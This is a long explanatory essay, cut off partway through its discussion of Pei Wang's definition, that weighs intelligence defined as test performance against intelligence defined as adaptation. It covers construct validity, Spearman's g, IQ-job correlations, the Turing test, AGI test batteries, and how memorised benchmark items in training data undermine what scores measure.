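# Intelligence as adaptation or as test performance, and why memorised benchmarks stop measuring it

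## What a test score is meant to show

Intelligence tests for people and benchmarks for AI systems both turn answers to a fixed set of questions into a score. Psychologists and AI researchers disagree about how that score relates to intelligence. Some define intelligence as how well a system performs on such tasks, while others define it as how well a system adapts to situations it has not met before. This old disagreement now matters in practice because AI systems learn from huge collections of text, which can include the test questions and their answers.

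Suppose two systems each get ninety problems right on an exam of a hundred school arithmetic problems. System A worked out its answers, while System B had read all the problems with their solutions and reproduced ninety of them. Both scores accurately record the exam results, but only A's is a good prediction of how the system would do on similar problems. If the numbers in every problem were changed, A should still get about ninety right. B might get almost none, or it might do quite well, since a system that has seen the answers may also be able to do arithmetic. B's score is therefore useless for finding out whether B can do arithmetic.

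The example raises two questions that are easy to confuse: what intelligence is, and when a test measures it. Someone who defines intelligence as good performance can still reject B's ninety, because the examiner wanted to know about arithmetic problems in general and B's score covers only these hundred. Someone who defines intelligence as adaptation can accept A's ninety as sound evidence of skill at arithmetic but deny that it shows much intelligence, since A may have practised this kind of problem extensively.

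### Constructs and the tests that stand in for them

Nobody can observe arithmetic ability directly, only answers to arithmetic questions. Psychologists call the underlying ability a construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a construct as an attribute that testers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. A test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect that attribute and not something else.

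Their own example shows how a tester argues for it. Imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) If the tester claims only that the scores predict sweating, the correlation is enough. But a claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety is open to the objection that it may measure academic ambition instead, because ambitious students may also sweat over bad marks. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Ambition should correlate with vocational aim, so the tester can reject the ambition explanation. The argument rests on the whole pattern, including the near-zero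 correlations.

Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their schoolteachers' judgements. In 1955 Cronbach and Meehl wrote that if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained of the child's stupidity, psychologists would believe the score and ask what had distorted the teachers' opinion. They compared the test to a thermometer, which people first trusted because it roughly matched the sense of touch and now trust over touch. Physicists later explained why mercury expands with heat, but no theory of intelligence commands the same agreement, which is one reason the argument over its definition has lasted.

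A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The construct, or ability being tested, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to word problems, and the scoring rule checks whether each answer exactly matches the correct one. GSM8K measures reasoning imperfectly because the problems also require reading comprehension, and a model that reasons well but multiplies badly will lose marks. To reduce arithmetic errors, GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator.

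Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the subject matter, since a benchmark measures an abstract construct indirectly and has no definite unit, unlike a ruler measuring length. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nevertheless tend to report benchmark results as if they were abilities, so that a good score on a maths benchmark is reported as "mathematical reasoning".

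If benchmark labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" name distinct abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models in much the same order, and a knowledge benchmark should rank them somewhat differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) tested this on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings agreed as strongly between benchmarks with different labels as between benchmarks with the same label. The labels may be wrong, or the models may differ mainly in one overall ability, so that the stronger model wins nearly everywhere, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The correlations alone do not show which explanation is right.

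### What the taker brings to the test

In 1943 the psychologist Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into two parts. Fluid intelligence is reasoning about new problems, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallised intelligence is using knowledge already acquired, such as explaining what a ledger is.

Whether a question tests fluid reasoning depends on the taker as well as the question. A shape puzzle calls for fluid reasoning the first time someone sees one, but someone who has practised two hundred puzzles of the same design mostly has to recognise which trick applies. Designers of human tests can often assume that most takers have not had that practice, but designers of AI tests cannot, because language models learn from a good part of the public web.

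Memorisation here means producing an answer by recalling it or a close variant without working it out, as a child does when reciting "seven eights are fifty-six". Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those met in training, as when the same child works out 17 × 8 without having seen it before. A single right answer seldom shows which of the two produced it, so the tester has to change the question and see whether the answer is still right.

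Clever Hans was a horse in Germany that tapped out the answers to arithmetic questions with his hoof, and an investigation in 1904 judged the ability genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans was stopping in response to small changes in the questioner's expression. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, which is based on a 2025 lecture, and argues that AI testers should vary the conditions of their tests as Pfungst did.

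Mitchell's own example uses letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" An earlier paper had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of a group of analogy tests that included these puzzles. Mitchell and Martha Lewis rewrote the puzzles with a shuffled alphabet or with symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models they tested did substantially worse. Those models are now several generations old, so the finding is no guide to current systems. But the changed test revealed that the models' success on the original puzzles had relied on the familiar alphabet.

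### How developers train a language model, and how testers examine it

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. To train one, developers first gather text, often from Common Crawl, a non-profit snapshot of the web with billions of pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text for SmolLM3, an openly documented model, at 11.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers filter the text and remove duplicate pages, partly because repetition encourages a model to memorise. If someone has posted a benchmark's questions and answers on a web page, that page can end up in the training text.

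Pretraining comes next. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm nudges the weights so that the real next token becomes more probable. In symbols, training raises the sum

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁ ; Θ)

where Θ stands for the weights and each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to token uᵢ after seeing the k tokens before it. Nothing in this sum separates a model that can multiply from one that has stored the string "7 × 8 = 56". Both give a high probability to "56", and training rewards both. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and it yields a base model that continues text fluently but does not yet reliably follow instructions.

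Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want, some written by people and some generated by larger models. They also use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward may come from human preferences between answers or, in mathematics and coding, from a program that checks whether the answer is correct. Most benchmark items have the same form as these mathematics and coding problems, a question with a checkable answer, so a benchmark's own questions or close imitations of them could easily be used in this training. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, so the tests influence the finished model in this way too.

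Outsiders usually cannot check what a model was trained on. A few projects, such as OLMo and Pythia, publish their training text, but van Duijn and colleagues note that commercial developers seldom disclose full details of how they train their models.

A tester gives the model each test item, often several times because its answers vary, and a program marks the results. If marking needs judgement, another language model may do it using a written rubric. The software around the model, called the harness, determines what the model sees and remembers and whether it has tools such as a calculator, so the same model can get different scores with different harnesses.

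Testers also adjust prompts and settings to get a model's best performance, and in doing so they can tailor the set-up to the same questions they use for the reported score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine governments and the European Union, recommends splitting the items to prevent this. Testers use a handful for exploration and typically 70–80% for tuning, and leave the remaining 20–30% untouched until the final run. The split guards against the effects of the tester's adjustments, but not against items that were in the model's training data.

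To test whether a system can solve new problems, the tester needs held-out items, which the system did not see in training, such as a problem that a teacher makes up on the morning of the exam. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2026), launched a more elaborate version in July. Organisations supply private datasets, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment to keep the evaluation data out of training sets. The programme began with three tests and results from one model.

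### The items as a sample of unseen cases

Every exam relies on the assumption, rarely stated, that its tasks are a sample of a larger set. A driving examiner who watches someone park twice treats those two spaces as a sample of all the spaces the driver will meet later. Cronbach and Meehl wrote of test items as a sample from a "universe" in which the investigator is interested, and Bean and colleagues describe benchmark items in nearly the same terms.

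NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a system answers correctly, from generalized accuracy, the share it would answer correctly across the wider universe of similar questions. The margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy because the benchmark contains only a selection of those questions. Two models can therefore differ reliably on the benchmark without differing reliably on the wider set.

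A benchmark's questions can be a poor sample even when no system has memorised them. Bean and colleagues found that 12.3% of benchmarks took their items solely from readily available datasets. They point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a competition exam. Students sit AIME without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a high score does not show how well a model handles awkward ones. An expert can spot that flaw by reading the questions, but can't detect memorisation this way because it leaves the questions unchanged. The same hundred problems can be a fair sample for one system and a worthless one for another that has memorised them.

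A got ninety of the hundred problems right, so the standard error of its score is the standard deviation of its results, 0.3, divided by the square root of 100, or three percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for A's accuracy on the wider set of problems then runs from about 84% to 96%. This assumes that A was no more familiar with these hundred problems than with any others. B also got ninety right, so the formula gives the same interval, but B had already read these problems and not the rest. If B would get 40% of fresh problems right, even the bottom of the interval is more than forty points too high. A longer exam would not help. If B had read ten thousand problems and reproduced nine thousand of the answers, the margin of error would shrink to about half a point, but B would still get 40% of fresh problems right.

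## The case for defining intelligence by performance

The definition of intelligence as performance comes from human testing. In the early 1920s, Americans were arguing about the intelligence tests that the army had given during the First World War, from which army psychologists had concluded that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, published in *The New Republic*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) warned that the numerical results made it easy to mistake the test for something like a foot rule. People have learned to isolate length in anything, whether soldiers or bricks, but Lippmann thought an intelligence test was a quite different sort of measure.

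In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring (1923) wrote, "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this definition narrow and meant it as a starting point, to be extended as observation allowed. He also wished that psychologists had picked a more technical word, since "intelligence" ordinarily means much more. He started there because testing had produced some solid facts. People's scores differ widely, and trying harder on a second attempt hardly changes them. Different tests rank people in roughly the same order. Children improve until about fourteen but tend to keep their rank among children of their age.

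Boring's sentence is an operational definition, which fixes a word's meaning by giving a procedure for measuring it. The psychologist Edward Tolman, for example, defined hunger in his rats as the time since their last feeding. The name comes from the work of the physicist Percy Bridgman, who produced pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. Every existing gauge broke down, so he had to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), Bridgman wrote in 1927 that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Boring had reached much the same position four years earlier, and he later championed Bridgman's approach in psychology.

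### What the scores have in common

Boring's definition is of interest largely because people's scores on different tests are related. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared people's results in subjects as different as Classics, French, mathematics and music, and found that those who did well in one tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern across all kinds of mental tests and call it the positive manifold.

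Spearman explained it with a single general factor, g. In his model a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢ g + sᵢ

where g is the person's general ability, λᵢ is how strongly the test depends on it, and sᵢ is whatever ability is special to that test. Put x and g on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation 1. If the special abilities are unrelated to g and to one another, the correlation between tests i and j is simply λᵢλⱼ. A vocabulary test with λ = 0.8 and a memory test with λ = 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. When a tester adds up many tests, the special abilities largely cancel out and the total mostly reflects g. Boring compared g to the power of an engine and a special ability to the machine that the engine drives. Nobody can observe power without some machine for it to drive, so he concluded that no test measures pure intelligence.

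Most modern IQ tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which grew out of Cattell's division between fluid and crystallised intelligence. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes the theory's three levels: g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and processing speed below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kovacs and Conway (2019) report that fluid reasoning predicts the other broad abilities best and is statistically almost indistinguishable from g. This supports defining intelligence by performance, because it means that an ordinary battery of tests ranks people much as their ability to solve unfamiliar problems would.

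Test scores also predict how people do outside the test. Kuncel (2010) reviewed their use in predicting performance in college, graduate school and jobs. *General mental ability in the world of work* (2004) claimed that general mental ability predicts both the level of job that people reach and how well they do it, better than experience or any other trait.

The usual figure at the time for the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. They observed a correlation of 0.28 and raised it to allow for errors in measuring job performance and for range restriction, which arises because researchers can only study people whom employers hired. Similarly, height may matter a great deal for scoring points in basketball among people in general but predict points only weakly among professional players, because teams hire hardly anyone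 short.

Much of the dispute is about that second correction. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes flaws in how earlier reviews made it and gives a revised estimate of 0.31 from twentieth-century data. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023) used only data from this century. It pooled 153 samples with 40,740 people and found an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after correction.

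These correlations can be converted into the chance that, of two workers picked at random, the one with the higher test score is better at the job. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, that chance is about 67% at a correlation of 0.51, 60% at 0.31 and 57% at 0.22. Choosing between the two workers by coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

Other psychologists think the new figures are too low. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, argue that they lead to several paradoxes. Sackett's group left out the correction for range restriction, reasoning that employers had rarely used the tests to choose the people in these samples. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, a 2023 reply, objects that employers have long selected people for mental ability and that the new estimates do not account for job complexity.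 The objection about selection seems fair, because an employer who never gives a test may still hire by qualifications that go with high scores. The estimate of 0.22 may well be too low, although that does not justify returning to 0.51. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) has since restated the case for using the tests. Both sides accept that the correlation is positive.

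### Intelligence as an index

Spearman's model makes g a cause of the scores, much as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer the patient uses. But Kovacs (2016) points out that nobody has identified such a cause and that psychologists don't agree on what kind of thing g is. Other mechanisms could produce the same correlations. Kovacs and Conway's theory is that different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes. On the mutualism theory, abilities help one another grow. A child with a good memory learns words faster, and a child who knows more words finds it easier to remember what people say, so memory and vocabulary end up correlated although no single thing caused both.

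Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) used mutualism to defend Boring in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*. If mutualism is right, g is an index like the Dow Jones average, which summarises the share prices of a list of companies but does not cause them to rise. Likewise, an IQ score summarises a list of test results, and there is no further quantity behind it that the test might fail to capture. Looking for a gene or brain area for g would then be pointless, although a component such as working memory may well have an identifiable basis in the brain.

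An index also has no single correct set of components. Van der Maas and colleagues say people should choose the tests on practical grounds, such as how well the total predicts success in education or work. They even allow that the number of books a person owns might belong in the index. *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?*, an article from the personnel-testing research organisation HumRRO, reports that in Sackett's revised figures structured interviews predicted job performance better than cognitive tests did. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers on a fixed scale. If predicting job success were all that mattered, such an interview would be a better intelligence test than an IQ test. Van der Maas and colleagues could answer that an index's purpose decides what goes into it, and they doubt that "measurement"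 is the right word for what an index does. Their conclusion also depends on mutualism, which is one of several theories still under debate.

### Turing's replacement for "Can machines think?"

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing also replaced a disputed word with a test. He thought that settling "Can machines think?" by how people use the words would turn it into an opinion poll. So he proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Typing hides the players' looks and voices, while the questions can cover poetry, arithmetic, chess or almost anything else.

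Turing offered the imitation game as a criterion for thinking, and did not claim that it defined thinking. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose. But he thought this objection did not matter if a machine could play well.

Turing also answered the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that by this standard nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He suggested that Jefferson would accept the sort of oral examination used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner asks a machine that has written "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well,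 and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. Turing therefore had memorisation in mind, and his remedy was to test performance further. The student can't prepare by memorising a fixed list of questions, as is possible with a benchmark, because the examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer.

In 1950, Turing expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people.

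### Batteries and tiers for AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with the range of abilities that people have. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, gave each a weight of 10%, and adapted tests designed for people. A system that does everything on the list gets 100%. These are the results for two OpenAI models:

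| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

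Both models are now well behind the best systems, so the table is more useful for seeing how the definition works. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, such as recalling yesterday's conversation. The total depends on how the scores are weighted and combined. If memory storage counted for a fifth and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would get about 51%. If the scores were multiplied instead of added, it would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights may be reasonable and recommend publishing the whole profile with the total. They also specify kinds of task instead of a fixed set of questions, and tell evaluators to guard against contamination by rephrasing questions or using similar new ones.

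The battery includes a test called adaptation, in which the test taker must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback of "right" or "wrong". It accounts for 1% of the total, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Storing new memories, which also bears on adjusting to new situations, accounts for 10%. Someone who thinks that intelligence is adaptation would put most of the weight on those two.

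*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and two colleagues (2026), argues that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. The four work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They judge performance by three tiers, according to an account by Erika Johnson published by the University of California. The first requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had met the first two tiers and that general intelligence does not require the third.

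Defenders of the performance definition answer most objections by saying that critics ask more of machines than of people. People have false memories too, they argue, so a model's inventions don't disqualify it. A chess master who needed ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who needed one year, so a model's need for large amounts of training data doesn't count against it either. The argument about training data only works for someone who already accepts the performance definition, because on the adaptation view, intelligence depends partly on how much experience a system needs to learn a skill.

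### The argument from evidence

The main argument for all these definitions is that we can see only what someone does with an ability, not the ability itself, so nobody could check whether someone met a definition that required more than performance. Tests make performance public, because two examiners with the same answer key will give the same mark, and other people can repeat the test. Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, and argue that we should judge machines the same way.

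The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputed that last step in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. He argued that a shopper can reasonably judge at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree, but not after learning that many people have been making convincing imitations. What we know about a thing's origin is also evidence. When we infer that other people are intelligent from what they say, it matters that we know they have brains like ours. Maudlin added that a large enough table of stored answers could pass a typed test with no intelligence at all.

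Defenders of the performance definition can accept much of this. Knowing that a lawyer is human lets an employer assume many abilities that the bar exam did not test, such as finding the courthouse. Nobody can assume these abilities in a machine, so testers have to check for them. Maudlin's point is then an argument for testing machines on a wider range of abilities than people.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) made a different objection in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He argued that people built language models and know that they work by predicting tokens, so this mechanism explains what the models do without any need to add intelligence. But a complete account of the brain would explain human behaviour too, and few people would conclude that humans aren't intelligent. It's also doubtful how much "predicting tokens" explains, since training rewards a right answer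 whether the model worked it out or recalled it.

Even if performance is the only evidence of intelligence, intelligence could still be something more than performance. For centuries doctors could recognise malaria only by its symptoms, but the disease was always an infection with a parasite. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that nobody has found an equivalent of the parasite for g, and that according to the mutualism theory there isn't one.

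### Circularity and the multiplying of concepts

If intelligence is defined as whatever the test measures, nobody can ask how well the test measures it. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits this objection to the philosopher Donald Gillies. The objection succeeds against the strict form of the definition, which would also make System B's memorised score of ninety a perfect measure of whatever that exam measures.

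Boring avoided the problem by treating the definition as provisional. He started with the tests, looked at what else correlated with the scores, and let the results change the definition. Later psychologists who used operational definitions also treated them as working tools that covered part of a concept's meaning. The claim that the tests predict school marks or job performance isn't circular, since it could have turned out false. But a tester who revises the definition to fit other evidence is no longer saying that intelligence is only what the tests test. This milder position is close to that of Cronbach and Meehl, who wanted a pattern of evidence for a construct.

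A related objection starts from Bridgman's own principle that different operations define different concepts. Strictly, length measured with a ruler and length measured with light would be two concepts, and every new edition of an IQ test and every new benchmark would create a new kind of intelligence. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this would break science into endless separate concepts. Bridgman answered that two procedures can share a name if they give the same numbers wherever both apply. Mental tests meet this condition only roughly, as Boring had noticed when different tests ranked people in nearly the same order.

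How well this answer works depends on what explains g. If a general ability causes the scores, testers can replace one good test with another and still measure the same thing, but then intelligence is that ability and Boring's definition is false. If g is an index, Boring is right, but changing the tests changes what the score means, just as changing the companies in the Dow changes what it measures. Van der Maas and colleagues accept this, and add that two such indexes may still be highly correlated.

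### From people to machines

People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone and can do nothing else. Boring wrote that maze learning in animals could not count as a test of intelligence until someone had shown that it correlated with the other tests. By his rule, an IQ test is not evidence about a machine's intelligence until someone has established those correlations among machines. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same point about human test batteries adapted for machines. It is an open question whether the items measure the same property in a machine, and their long record with people can't answer it.

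One reply is to test each ability separately instead of relying on correlations, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The calculator would then get a few marks for mathematics and speed and almost nothing else. But their list of abilities comes from studies of how people differ. An ability that nearly all adults have to the same degree, such as knowing that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard, produces no correlations and so can be missing from such a list. A machine might lack that ability and still do well.

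Another reply is to look for a general factor among AI systems. In *Defining intelligence* (2024), the psychologists Gignac and Szodorai propose treating AGI as whatever different systems' performances have in common, the counterpart of g in people. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite research linking many of these abilities to the amount of computing used in pretraining. But more computing generally goes with more training text, which gives a model more chances to see the test questions. A common factor among models could therefore reflect reasoning, exposure to the questions, or both. It also depends on which systems the researcher includes, and adding chess programs and calculators would weaken it.

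Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that a score always reflects both a system's capacity and the material it has already seen. A system may fail a question because it can't reason or because it never came across the subject, and it may succeed because the answer was in its training data. They conclude that no collection of such scores can establish general intelligence, however many tiers it has. This conclusion goes too far, because testers can rule out some prior exposure by writing new questions. But the objection does apply to any benchmark whose questions were public when the developers gathered their training text.

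Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence operationally as the maximal capacity to complete a "novel standardized task" that examiners can mark objectively. Ideally, the test-taker doesn't even know what type of question to expect. They call success on familiar tasks achievement or expertise, and in 2024 they judged that AI systems had shown much more evidence of achievement and expertise than of intelligence. Their definition is still based on performance, with public tests and agreed marking, but to apply it the tester has to know what the system has encountered before.

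## The case for defining intelligence as adaptation

On the rival view, intelligence is the ability to adjust to unfamiliar situations. Its supporters can explain what is wrong with a memorised score without a special rule about test questions. System B's score of ninety shows nothing about its ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, which is what they mean by intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence by performance, so they had to add novelty as a separate condition.

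The view that intelligence is adaptation is as old as practical intelligence testing. In 1905 Binet and the psychiatrist Théodore Simon presented their scale, the first widely used intelligence test according to the entry *Intelligence test* in DicoPolHiS, an online dictionary of the politics of health. Binet (1905) wrote in *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* that the fundamental faculty in intelligence is judgement, which he also called good sense, practical sense, initiative and "the faculty of adapting one's self to circumstances".

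Binet tried to keep schooling out of his tests. Children had nothing to read or write, and he left out any test that they could pass by rote learning. He did not treat a good memory as proof of intelligence either. He and his colleagues were studying a girl who plainly had an intellectual disability, yet when they measured her memory, it was far better than their own. When he did include a memory test, he tried to word it to tempt the child into an absurd answer, because he thought absurd mistakes showed a lack of judgement.

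However, Binet's scale gave children little chance to adapt. A session could last no more than twenty minutes, or about two minutes a test, so he dropped an exercise in which children had five minutes to learn a passage by heart. He also wanted to measure only the child's present state. A child who answered sensibly showed judgement about something unfamiliar, but the examiner never saw whether the child improved with experience.

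### Psychologists after Binet

The German psychologist William Stern, who proposed the intelligence quotient, described intelligence as a general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. In a 1921 symposium, two years before Boring's article, the psychologists S. S. Colvin, L. L. Thurstone and R. Pintner all mentioned adaptation to the environment, according to *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*. Lewis Terman instead named abstract thinking, and H. Woodrow named the capacity to acquire capacity.

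The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget treated intelligence as a form of adaptation with two sides, assimilation and accommodation. A baby who picks up a new toy with the grip it already uses for a rattle is assimilating the toy into an existing habit. If the toy is too wide and the baby learns to open its hand further, it is accommodating the toy by changing the habit. People often credit Piaget with saying that intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do, but Gignac and Szodorai note that nobody has found a definitive source for the saying.

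David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests became standard, included the capacity "to deal effectively with his environment" in his definition of intelligence. A 1996 report from an American Psychological Association task force also listed adapting effectively to the environment among the abilities in which people differ, alongside reasoning and learning from experience.

There is wide agreement, then, that the purpose of intelligence is adaptation. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* argues that even the symposium's other answers fit this view, because people learn and reason in order to adapt. But that purpose alone doesn't define intelligence, since thick fur also helps an animal cope with its surroundings. Anyone who defines intelligence as adaptation has to say which kind of adaptation they mean.

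Robert Sternberg, the psychologist who has done most in recent decades to develop the idea, argues in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (2019) that psychologists define intelligence as adaptation and then measure something else. He accepts that mental tests correlate with one another, but says this shows only that they have something in common, which need not be intelligence. He is also unpersuaded by the tests' correlations with school grades and professional success, because those are what Western societies happen to value. Height also correlates with success, but nobody calls it intelligence. Cultural differences are a difficulty for van der Maas and colleagues too, because they would choose the tests in their index on practical grounds, and what is practical varies between cultures.

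Sternberg's own research included Yup'ik children in Alaska who could drive a dog sled for scores of miles across the winter tundra, from one fishing village to another, with no obvious landmarks. He writes that most of their teachers would have died trying. The children had clearly mastered something difficult that no IQ test covers. But they had grown up with sleds and tundra and their teachers mostly had not, so the comparison doesn't show who would adjust better to a place that was new to both. Their skill is closer to Cattell's crystallised intelligence, based on a different culture's knowledge.

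### Fit, evolution and learning

Writers on this subject use "adaptation" in three senses. It can mean the fit between a trait and an environment, as when a polar bear's white fur suits the Arctic, or the evolutionary process that gave polar bears that fur over many generations. It can also mean a change in behaviour within one animal's lifetime, as when a bear learns to raid the bins in a nearby town.

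Intelligence can't be the same as fit to an environment, because grass would then be as intelligent as people. In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam point out that grasses flourish all over the world without planning, and that every species alive today is a success simply because it still exists.

Evolution can adapt a species without any of its members having to learn. New traits arise whether or not they would be useful, and natural selection keeps the useful ones. When bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic this way, the population changes because the vulnerable ones die. If this process counted as intelligence, the intelligence would belong to the species, not to its members.

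That leaves adjustment within a lifetime, the only sense of adaptation in which an individual deals with something new to it. An inherited response suits the conditions the animal's ancestors lived in, much as System B's stored answers work as long as the questions stay the same.

Desmond and Haslam themselves draw a more sceptical conclusion. They think "intelligence" is a label for a jumble of traits that helped human ancestors thrive, and that we apply it to animals when their behaviour surprises us. California ground squirrels seem clever to people when they chew discarded rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur to disguise their scent. They don't seem clever when they freeze in front of a car, although freezing is an inherited response that hides them from predators that look for movement. Surprise is a poor guide to intelligence, but anyone can check whether a squirrel stops freezing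 after a few narrow escapes, and the result won't depend on what the observer expected.

Sternberg rejects the lifetime sense, calling individual adaptation "a biologically vacuous concept" because evolutionary biologists study species and larger groups and pay little attention to individuals. In his view, behaviour is adaptively intelligent if it helps a species or its gene pool to survive and thrive. He therefore counts climate change, nuclear weapons and the overuse of antibiotics as failures of intelligence, even though many of the people responsible would do well on an IQ test.

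One can share Sternberg's alarm and still doubt his definition. Whether an invention helps humanity survive depends on how other people use it, and it may take centuries to find out. By his definition, a chemist who develops an antibiotic would become less intelligent if doctors later prescribed it too freely. Sternberg answers that intelligence that destroys its owners hardly deserves the name, but we can call such people unwise, and he has himself treated wisdom as a separate ingredient.

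### Wang's definition for machines

A definition of intelligence that depends on the survival of a species cannot apply to a machine, but one that the computer scientist Pei Wang first proposed in 1995 can. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) develops it more fully, defining intelligence as an information-processing system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) reports that 56% of the researchers and engineers in a 2018 survey agreed with this definition, more than with any of the eight others offered.

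A system has sufficient knowledge if it already knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly. It has sufficient resources if it can afford the time and memory to run that procedure. A program that sorts a list of names alphabetically has both, so Wang regards it as useful but not intelligent, however fast it runs. For a system to lack them in the relevant way, it must meet three conditions, each of which excludes something. A delivery driver meets all three:

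- **Finite.** The driver has limited attention and memory and must decide how to spend them. This condition excludes theoretical models that use unlimited computing to consider every possibility, including the ideal agent that accompanies Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as success across many environments.
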